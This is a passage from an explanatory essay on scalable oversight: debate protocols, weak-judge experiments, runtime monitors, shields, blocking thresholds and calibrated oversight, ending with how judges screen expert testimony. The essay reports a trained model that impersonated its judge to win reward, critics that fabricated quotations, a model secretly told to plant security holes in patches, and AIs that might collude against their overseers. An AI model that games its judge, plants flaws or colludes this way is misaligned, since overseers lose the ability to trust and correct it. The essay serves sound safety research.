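Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a woman tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she can always answer correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference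 himself.

An interactive proof must have two properties. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever, can convince it of a false one except with a small probability. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that

IP = PSPACE.

IP is the set of problems that have such proofs when the verifier's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that stays within the same kind of limit, however long it takes. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, so a verifier that asks well-chosen random questions can probably check far more than one that reads a certificate. The number of rounds must be able to grow with the problem's size, though, because theorists believe that proofs with a fixed number of rounds can't go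 beyond NP.

The theorem doesn't limit the prover's intelligence, so it is among the most encouraging results in this area for someone who wants a weak monitor. But the verifier's random choices must be unpredictable, and the prover may need enormous computing power even to prove something true. Because the proof works by turning the computation into algebra, the problem must also have a complete formal description, and nobody has one for what a user meant by "tidy up my files".

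### Two strong parties and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, who can be human, decides which wins. They hoped that a false claim would lose because the opponent could find the flaw and show it to the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One system writes the change, and another claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a particular input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to find out which version the company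 runs, and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with a reasonable amount of time can use a debate to decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who reads only one side's argument can decide only problems in NP. Interactive proofs can also decide any problem in PSPACE, but a debate can end in a question that a person answers. The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, something that answers questions without anyone having to describe how it works.

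The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. For a problem that a circuit of *s* logic gates can solve, the number is at most

log₂ *s* + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. Each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller part of the computation, so the number of exchanges grows far more slowly than the computation does.

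These results assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge answers the final question correctly. If the judge has a systematic bias, a debater can steer the debate towards it. The debaters must also compete, and Yudkowsky warns that sufficiently capable AIs might instead cooperate against the people who set them up as opponents.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an honest debater may be unable to expose an opponent's bad argument. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Whichever range the honest debater challenges,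 the dishonest one can divide it again in the same way. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up in early experiments with debate before anyone had a theory of it.

One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument beforehand in steps that a person could judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes such a protocol, with cross-examination. The debaters need only a reasonable amount of time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle grows more slowly than the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, an argument by a single prover can replace the debate with the same guarantees, so in theory an operator may not need a second strong system. But a complete argument is hard to write, because for the software change it would have to explain every piece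 of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper, avoids this by changing what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each claim is to be true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
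4. At the bottom, human judgment settles a small claim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's errors, and gains more if the errors were large.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that one is definitely false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice knows no more than he does, so she can't reliably take advantage of any of his estimates, and the obfuscation no longer helps her.

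The theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, can answer all the smaller claims herself and has a stable argument, then she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) however Bob plays. Here *d* is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures its stability. And for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to at most

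(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by computing more. So Alice does best by answering correctly.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with thirty steps that must all be right has a ρ of 30. If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even though her answer is true. Failing this way is sensible if false approvals are worse than false refusals, but it means that some good actions will never be approved.

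Authorisation tends to work like the thirty steps, because every condition must hold. Siu and colleagues' four questions about an action give a ρ of 4 if the action has to pass all of them. With *d* = 3, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/256. Bob's margin, η, has to be smaller still, and the bound on his computation grows with 1/η². If η is a hundredth of that reward, 1/η² is about 655 million. The bound covers the worst case, and real systems might need far less, but "moderately more computing power" is true in a theoretical sense and may not be a moderate amount in practice.

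The guarantee is also an average over many questions. In the version about trained debaters, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. If ε is 0.1%, that allows up to 5,000 wrong answers in a million. This error rate may be fine for a training signal, but in an action monitor, a single wrong answer could let through an action that wipes a database.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in the original theorem. The error came from a faulty definition of stability, and it suggests that checking a proof can be hard for experts too.

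### What weak judges do with a debate

Experiments have been less encouraging than the theorems. In early ones, human judges answered questions about a long story. Short debates didn't help them, but later debates did when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. That might only show that debaters are useful for finding quotations. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer, was smaller in these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

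Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a problem, the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and compared the results with consultancy. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts, first under consultancy and then with a critic.

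| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In the other three pairs, the critic was better and the judge kept checking. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

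Gemini 3 Flash benefited from the critic even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging, which is encouraging for weak monitors. In the three successful pairs, critics reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. If this carried over to action monitors, a critic would reduce the miss rate without raising the false block rate. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so an operator might not need a full debate.

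Elasky and colleagues also compared checking and solving directly. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged whether a solution was correct. Accepting every solution would have been right only as often as the solutions were, so the models had some skill at checking that they lacked at solving. But the same models did both tasks, and a monitor less capable than the agent starts at a disadvantage.

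*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI judges. Its 507 human participants, spread across five versions of the experiment, each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Debate helped, but guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is still too low for a monitor.

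Debate had very different effects on the AI judges that started without an implanted belief. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge apparently needs some minimum ability to benefit from others' arguments, which may confuse a weaker judge.

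Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and judges in the majority only 5.1%. An operator that escalates cases when a panel disagrees should therefore record each judge's verdict before the judges see one another's.

An agent that gets many attempts can also learn what its judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger Gemini model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or the critic.

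The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was rewarded for persuading it that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers instead of a judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because in most real tasks nobody has an answer key to show when to stop training.

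The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic made up quotations and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate teaches players to fool the judge by default, unless designers restrict them, and they don't know whether the benefits extend to tasks without clear right answers.

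### Which questions about an action have a certificate

Deciding whether an action is admissible involves several questions. For some of them, as in sudoku, an answer is much easier to check than to find. A weak monitor's ability to settle a question depends on whether somebody can give it a short justification it can check.

| Question | Possible certificate | What the monitor must do |
|---|---|---|
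| Is this repository public? | The server's record of its visibility | Read a setting |
| Has this payee passed verification? | An entry in the company's register | Look it up |
| Did the user ask for this file to be deleted? | The sentence in which the user asked | Understand plain English |
| Will this change lock users out? | If it will, a test that fails; if it won't, often nothing short | Run the test |
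| Is this what the user meant? | The user's confirmation; otherwise perhaps nothing | Ask, or use judgment |

A certificate is only useful if the agent can't forge it. If the agent can edit the register of payees, an entry in the register proves very little. The monitor should therefore get the server's record from the server, not from the agent's description of it. The certificate must also prove what the monitor needs to know. A record that an outage alarm is active doesn't rule out that the agent set it off.

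Where only one answer has a certificate, a critic can help a lot. In the earlier example, an agent tries to delete a folder of orders, and the monitor has no information about the backup server's failed disk. A critic that had read the error log could point to the line that records the failure, and even a simple monitor could check that line. Only the critic needs access to the log and enough ability to see why it matters. If the critic finds nothing, that is some evidence that the deletion is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the critic is and how thoroughly it searched, which the monitor may be unable to judge.

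Questions about what a user meant are harder to divide into small, checkable claims. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up storage, and it proposes to delete a folder of old video recordings. A critic might find a message from last week saying the user needed the recordings for a court case, which would nearly prove that the deletion is wrong. Without such a message, the debate may depend on whether people who say "free up storage" usually want to lose their old recordings, which takes the same kind of judgment as the original question. If the user never thought about the recordings, there may be no fact to check about what they meant.

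But admissibility is easier to check than the quality of Wentworth's fridge, because the monitor can ask the user. If the recordings are the user's to delete, their approval authorises the deletion, even though it doesn't prove that deleting them is good for the user. Asking works less well when users can't understand what they are approving, such as a login-system change that they can't read. It also takes time, and a user who has to confirm every action might as well do the work without an agent.

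## The case for a simple monitor that refuses when unsure

A monitor that can't determine whether an action is admissible can block it. If blocking does little harm, the monitor only has to be right about the actions it allows, and it can limit those to actions that are easy to judge.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but a much faster one is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. A simple checker goes through the output once to confirm that it is in order. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, and Sha points out that even a person could do it.

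As with sudoku, the answer is easy to check. But Sha's system also has an acceptable fallback when the check fails, so a bad answer wastes only time.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can only stop the program before its next step. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen. Any violation occurs at a definite step, and no later step can undo it.

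More exactly, let σ be an execution, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. A set Γ of permitted executions is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ.

"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, because every violation includes a first forbidden message that nothing the program does later can undo. To enforce this policy, a monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file yet.

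"Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" isn't a safety property, because no definite step violates it. If a customer has paid and the seller hasn't delivered, the seller might still deliver tomorrow. A monitor could stop the seller from doing anything else until it delivers, but the seller could then do nothing.

Schneider's proof relies on the fact that a monitor can't use information about what the program will do next. The program might stop at any moment, so whatever the monitor has allowed so far must already be acceptable. And if the monitor is going to reject an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets both conditions, and that judges each execution separately, is a safety property. Some policies aren't safety properties because they don't judge executions separately. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends partly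 on what it would have done if the secret had been different.

Not every safety property is enforceable, though. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting programs, because it can't stop time from passing. A monitor that can also insert its own actions can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

The theorem applies to intelligent monitors as much as to simple ones. Many rules for agents, such as never pushing code to a public repository, are safety properties. But a monitor must still recognise the forbidden step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and that whoever writes the policy has to find them all.

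A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than necessary also enforces the policy its operator wanted. For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file stops a program from sending the file's contents in a message, but it also blocks harmless messages.

### Judgment that errs on one side

Agents often propose to run a whole script, so a monitor may have to judge a program before it runs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well anyone can do this. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

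Similar reasoning shows that no checker can always tell whether a script would delete a company's customer records. For any program *P*, one can write a script that runs *P* without access to the records and then deletes them. The script deletes the records if and only if *P* halts, so a checker that was always right about such scripts could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

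This rules out a checker that never makes a mistake, but not one whose only mistakes are blocking harmless programs, like the earlier checker that bans loops. A checker that approved only scripts with no commands that can change a file would never miss a deletion, but it would block a harmless script containing a delete command that never runs. A cleverer checker could approve more scripts, but any checker that catches every harmful program must also block some harmless ones.

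Sometimes a monitor doesn't need to predict what the script will do. It can let the script run and stop it when it tries to delete a record. The monitor then has to watch individual file operations instead of the agent's commands, and stopping the script may leave a job half done.

### A simple controller guarding a complex one

Engineers have used a similar approach for aircraft and other machines since before language models existed. The Simplex architecture has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that decides which one controls the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

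The monitor only has to check whether the complex controller's command would leave the machine in a state from which the backup can recover. It doesn't have to determine whether the command is the best one, or even a correct one. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the machine unstable and accept all others.

He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The backup uses simpler methods developed for the Boeing 747, which engineers had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

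A backup can be much simpler than that. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling them and pulling them up in a fixed manoeuvre. This works whatever the pilot was trying to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to machines that use large general-purpose AI models, also stresses that the backup doesn't have to match what the complex controller can do.

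The original design relies on a backup that engineers have verified beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks made during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, the system prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

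The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. The monitor must switch while the backup can still help, but switching earlier than necessary wastes the complex controller's ability. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a self-driving car's monitor computes everywhere the car could soon be, and switches if any of those positions overlaps with an obstacle or with somewhere another car could be.

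### Shields that plan ahead

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a "shield" that prevents the system from taking unsafe actions during and after learning. The shield either gives the system a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

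One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes a valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second.

The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the learner to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nobody is using water. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is safe, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not. A monitor that waited until the tank was nearly full would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

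To build the shield, they treat the problem as a game against the environment, which may do anything that the shield's model of the world allows. A computer finds the set *W* of states from which the learner can stay safe forever, however the environment plays. In state *g*, after observation *l*, the shield permits the actions

{*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*},

where δ gives the next state. For the water tank, the game has just 602 states. The shield has no information about how energy use depends on the water level, which is the hard part of the learner's job, because safety doesn't depend on it.

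The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can really happen, though the model doesn't have to be precise. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, for example, the shield would still allow opening the valve at 93 litres, which could take the level to 102.

Some agents' tasks have the same structure as the cliff. Suppose an agent moves a company's database to a new server, and the database is unusable until the move is complete. If the monitor becomes unsure only halfway through and blocks the next step, the company is left without a usable database, so the monitor has to decide before the first step whether to allow the move.

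### What the guarantee needs

Simplex and shielding need a model of what can happen, a boundary between safe and unsafe states that a monitor can check, and a safe default. These are much easier to provide for a water tank than for a coding agent.

| Requirement | Water tank | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Limits on how fast water flows in and out | Everything a command could change, perhaps on other companies' machines |
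| Checkable boundary | More than 0 and less than 100 litres | Clear for "inside the company's network", unclear for "no more than the user wanted" |
| Safe default | Open or close the valve in time | Usually doing nothing or asking the user |

An operator can make the agent's situation more like the tank's. For example, the agent could work on a copy of the code, with no access to the internet or the company's real data. Any mistake it makes there can be undone, so the monitor only has to judge the few actions that affect the outside world, such as publishing the finished code. But these actions are often the hardest to judge, and the monitor still has to consider what is in the finished code before approving it.

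### Must a regulator model what it regulates?

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, provides a general argument against simple monitors. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), and people often summarise it as "only variety can destroy variety".

Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response a regulator can make, and the resulting outcome in each cell. If no column contains the same outcome twice, then

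number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

If an agent can cause 1,000 kinds of trouble and its monitor has ten responses, at least 100 different outcomes remain, and the operator probably wants very few of them. So the monitor seems to need nearly as many responses as the agent has ways of causing trouble.

Ashby later made a related argument with Roger Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable. They prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators chooses its response as a function *h* of the system's state. A regulator that sometimes responded to the same state in ways that led to different outcomes could reduce the entropy by favouring one of those outcomes, so it wouldn't be among the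 most successful. Conant and Ashby interpret *h* as a model of the system. If a monitor needs a model of its agent, the monitor of a very intelligent agent might have to be very intelligent too.

This proves less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a needlessly complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since entropy is zero if the agent always wipes the database. And *h*, the function from states to responses, can be extremely crude. For a monitor that blocks everything, *h* contains no useful information about the agent. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

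Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open but has no internal state that could change, so an observer can only attribute a fixed belief to it.

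So the theorems don't establish how detailed a monitor's model must be. A monitor that allows some actions and blocks others needs a function *h* that separates harmful actions from harmless ones, and computing *h* could take anything from a short program to a very capable model.

Ashby's law assumes that the same response never leads to the same outcome for two different problems, but blocking often does. Whether the monitor blocks a payment, an email or a deletion, nothing happens, so a single response can turn many kinds of trouble into the same harmless result. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, makes a similar objection using the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

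### When doing nothing does harm

That answer fails when the result of blocking depends on what the monitor blocked. Suppose an agent is defending a company's network against an attack and proposes a series of firewall changes. Blocking one change may make no difference, while blocking another may let the attackers in. The monitor therefore needs a wider range of responses or a better understanding of the attack.

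An aircraft always has this problem, because a pilot can't safely stop in mid-air. This is why Simplex has a backup controller instead of an off switch. A backup for the network agent would have to be able to defend a network, so it would no longer be very simple. In the earlier AI therapist example, doing nothing protects the patient's privacy but may let him die.

An operator can sometimes make inaction safer, for instance by having the agent propose changes a day before they are due, so that a person has time to review any the monitor blocks. This doesn't help during an attack. Someone who knows that the monitor blocks actions when unsure could also try to make ordinary work look suspicious, so that the monitor blocks it and the company can't function.

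### How sure the monitor should be

Sha mentions a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Refusing a dose the patient could safely have had leaves them in pain, but allowing one dose too many could kill them. The pump should therefore refuse even when a dose is probably safe. The worse an overdose is compared with untreated pain, the less likely it needs to be to justify refusing.

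Let *p* be the probability that an action is bad. Allowing a bad action does harm *H*, and wrongly blocking a good one costs *B*. The expected cost of allowing the action is *pH*, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a wrongful block costs $5 and a bad action does $495 of harm, the monitor should block whenever the probability that an action is bad exceeds 1%. If a bad action would do $1 million of harm, the threshold falls to about one in 200,000. Few monitors could estimate such a small probability reliably, so the operator might prefer to ban that type of action outright. When a wrongful block is as harmful as a bad action, the threshold is 50%, and "refuse when unsure" is no longer good advice.

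If asking a person costs $1 and the person always decides correctly, the monitor in the $5 and $495 example should escalate when *p* is between about 0.2% and 80%, allow actions below that range, and block those above it.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two monitors apply the 1% threshold to the same 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. One monitor, the good judge, separates bad actions from good ones fairly well, while the other, the poor judge, is confident about only a few simple types of action.

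| | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions allowed | 5 | 5 |
| Good actions allowed | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Good actions blocked | 400 | 7,900 |
| Bad share of allowed actions | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Bad share of blocked actions | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| Total cost | $4,475 | $41,975 |

Both monitors have a miss rate of 5%, so in that sense they are equally safe. But the poor judge makes up for its weak judgment with caution, so its false block rate is about 80%, compared with 4% for the good judge. Its total cost isn't much lower than the $49,500 cost of blocking everything.

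The poor judge also lets through more bad actions for each piece of work the agent completes. If users kept submitting new requests until they got all 9,500 good actions they needed, the poor judge would let through about 24 bad ones, assuming the new requests were similar to the old ones.

Refusing when unsure only makes a weak monitor safe if its probability estimates are accurate. Suppose it rates the 2,005 actions it allows as almost certainly fine, but 3% of them are actually bad. It would then let through about 60 bad actions instead of five. A weak monitor therefore needs to recognize which actions it can't judge reliably, which is itself a skill. A capable agent makes this harder if it selects actions that the monitor misjudges, as the AI guarding the diamond could.

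### Adjusting caution as results come in

An operator who doesn't trust a monitor's probabilities can adjust its caution according to how often things go wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. An agent suggests several actions and rates how useful each would be. The options always include a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker models, the overseers, then score every option, and the system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

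*U*(*a*) − λ Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a*₀)|.

Here *U* is the agent's rating, *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i*, and *a*₀ is the fallback. An action loses value if the overseers score it very differently from the fallback, and λ determines how much this matters. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong, and updates λ:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

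The operator chooses the target rate α and the step size η. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.03, so nine harmless actions cancel out one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / *n*,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough that the system always picks the fallback. The argument is short. The fallback does no harm, so λ starts to fall whenever it reaches λ̄, and it can never rise much above that. Too many violations would have pushed it higher. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the limit for a 10% target is 21% after 100 actions and about 10.1% after 10,000.

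The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. It also holds for poor overseers, as long as they never give another action exactly the same scores as the fallback. Poor overseers just make the system choose the fallback more often, as with the poor judge in the table.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite test. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the most thorough patch. The overseers were ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The fallback was a patch written with minimal effort.

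| Target rate | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but it solved far fewer problems than the agent without oversight. At the 10% target, it solved only 3.3 percentage points more problems than the fallback alone, compared with 17 points more for the agent without oversight.

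Oversight reduced performance less in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tempt players to behave unethically. With a 10% target, the violation rate in one game was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the agent's average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. In a second game, the violation rate was 8.2%.

The method also adapted when the agent's behaviour changed. In another version of the software experiment, the researchers raised the chance of a planted hole from 20% to 80% partway through. The violation rate after the increase was 6.1%, against a target of 5%. A majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted over time, let through 18.2%.

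The guarantee assumes that the system receives feedback after every action on how much harm that action did. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay or random errors in this feedback have little effect in the long run, but a consistent bias can have a lasting one. In the software experiment, they knew which patches contained security holes because they had arranged for them. An operator usually wouldn't know, and a hole that the overseers miss may go unnoticed for years. If nobody records the loss, the patch counts as harmless and the system becomes less cautious.

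A target rate also allows some violations. When nothing goes wrong, λ falls, and the system takes more risks until violations occur at about the target rate. This may be acceptable for untidy code or a rude email. But the system becomes more cautious only after it observes a loss, which is too late if the first loss is the company's only copy of its data. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, and that operators should combine it with monitoring of individual actions.

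## How judges without scientific training screen expert evidence

For a century, American trial judges have decided whether juries may hear witnesses who know far more about their subjects than the judges do. An expert witness, such as a chemist or an engineer, can offer opinions that an ordinary witness may not. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024) point out that such experts can easily sway judges and jurors who don't know the science. If one side objects to an expert, the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear. A judge may be as intelligent as the witness, so the gap between them is mostly one of knowledge and skill in a single field.

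### Counting heads

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the defence wanted an expert to testify about a lie detector test based on changes in blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow the testimony, because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field. Federal and state courts widely adopted general acceptance as their standard.

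Under *Frye*, a judge relies on what physiologists and psychologists think about whether blood pressure reveals lies, and doesn't need to form an independent view. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, describes this as essentially counting heads.

Critics of the *Frye* test complained that scientists' acceptance of a method is hard to measure, and that courts can't admit a sound new method until scientists accept it. The judge must also decide which field's acceptance counts. The *Frye* court looked to physiology and psychology, but professional lie detector examiners might have viewed the technique more favorably. Choosing the right field takes some understanding of the subject, though much less than evaluating the method itself.

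### Amateur scientists

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) made screening expert evidence harder for federal judges. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier patient data. The trial judge excluded this testimony because scientists didn't generally accept those methods as proof of cause.

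The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. Judges must find for themselves that the expert's reasoning is more likely than not reliable. The Court suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often it gives wrong answers
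- whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would require or allow judges to become "amateur scientists". The majority replied that it was confident federal judges could do the job. It also pointed out that weak testimony admitted by a judge could still be challenged through cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions to the jury, so other people would catch some of the judges' mistakes.

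The case then went back to a lower court, where Judge Alex Kozinski was less confident. *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?* recounts that he described judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". His court mostly considered where the experts' opinions had come from. It asked whether they had done the research before anyone sued or only for the lawsuit. If only for the lawsuit, it asked whether they could point to a textbook or journal article showing that at least a recognised minority of scientists used the same methods.

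The families' experts had prepared their research for the litigation, and no other scientists had reviewed it. The court applied the new test without having to settle the questions of chemistry, and it excluded the testimony, as it had under *Frye*.

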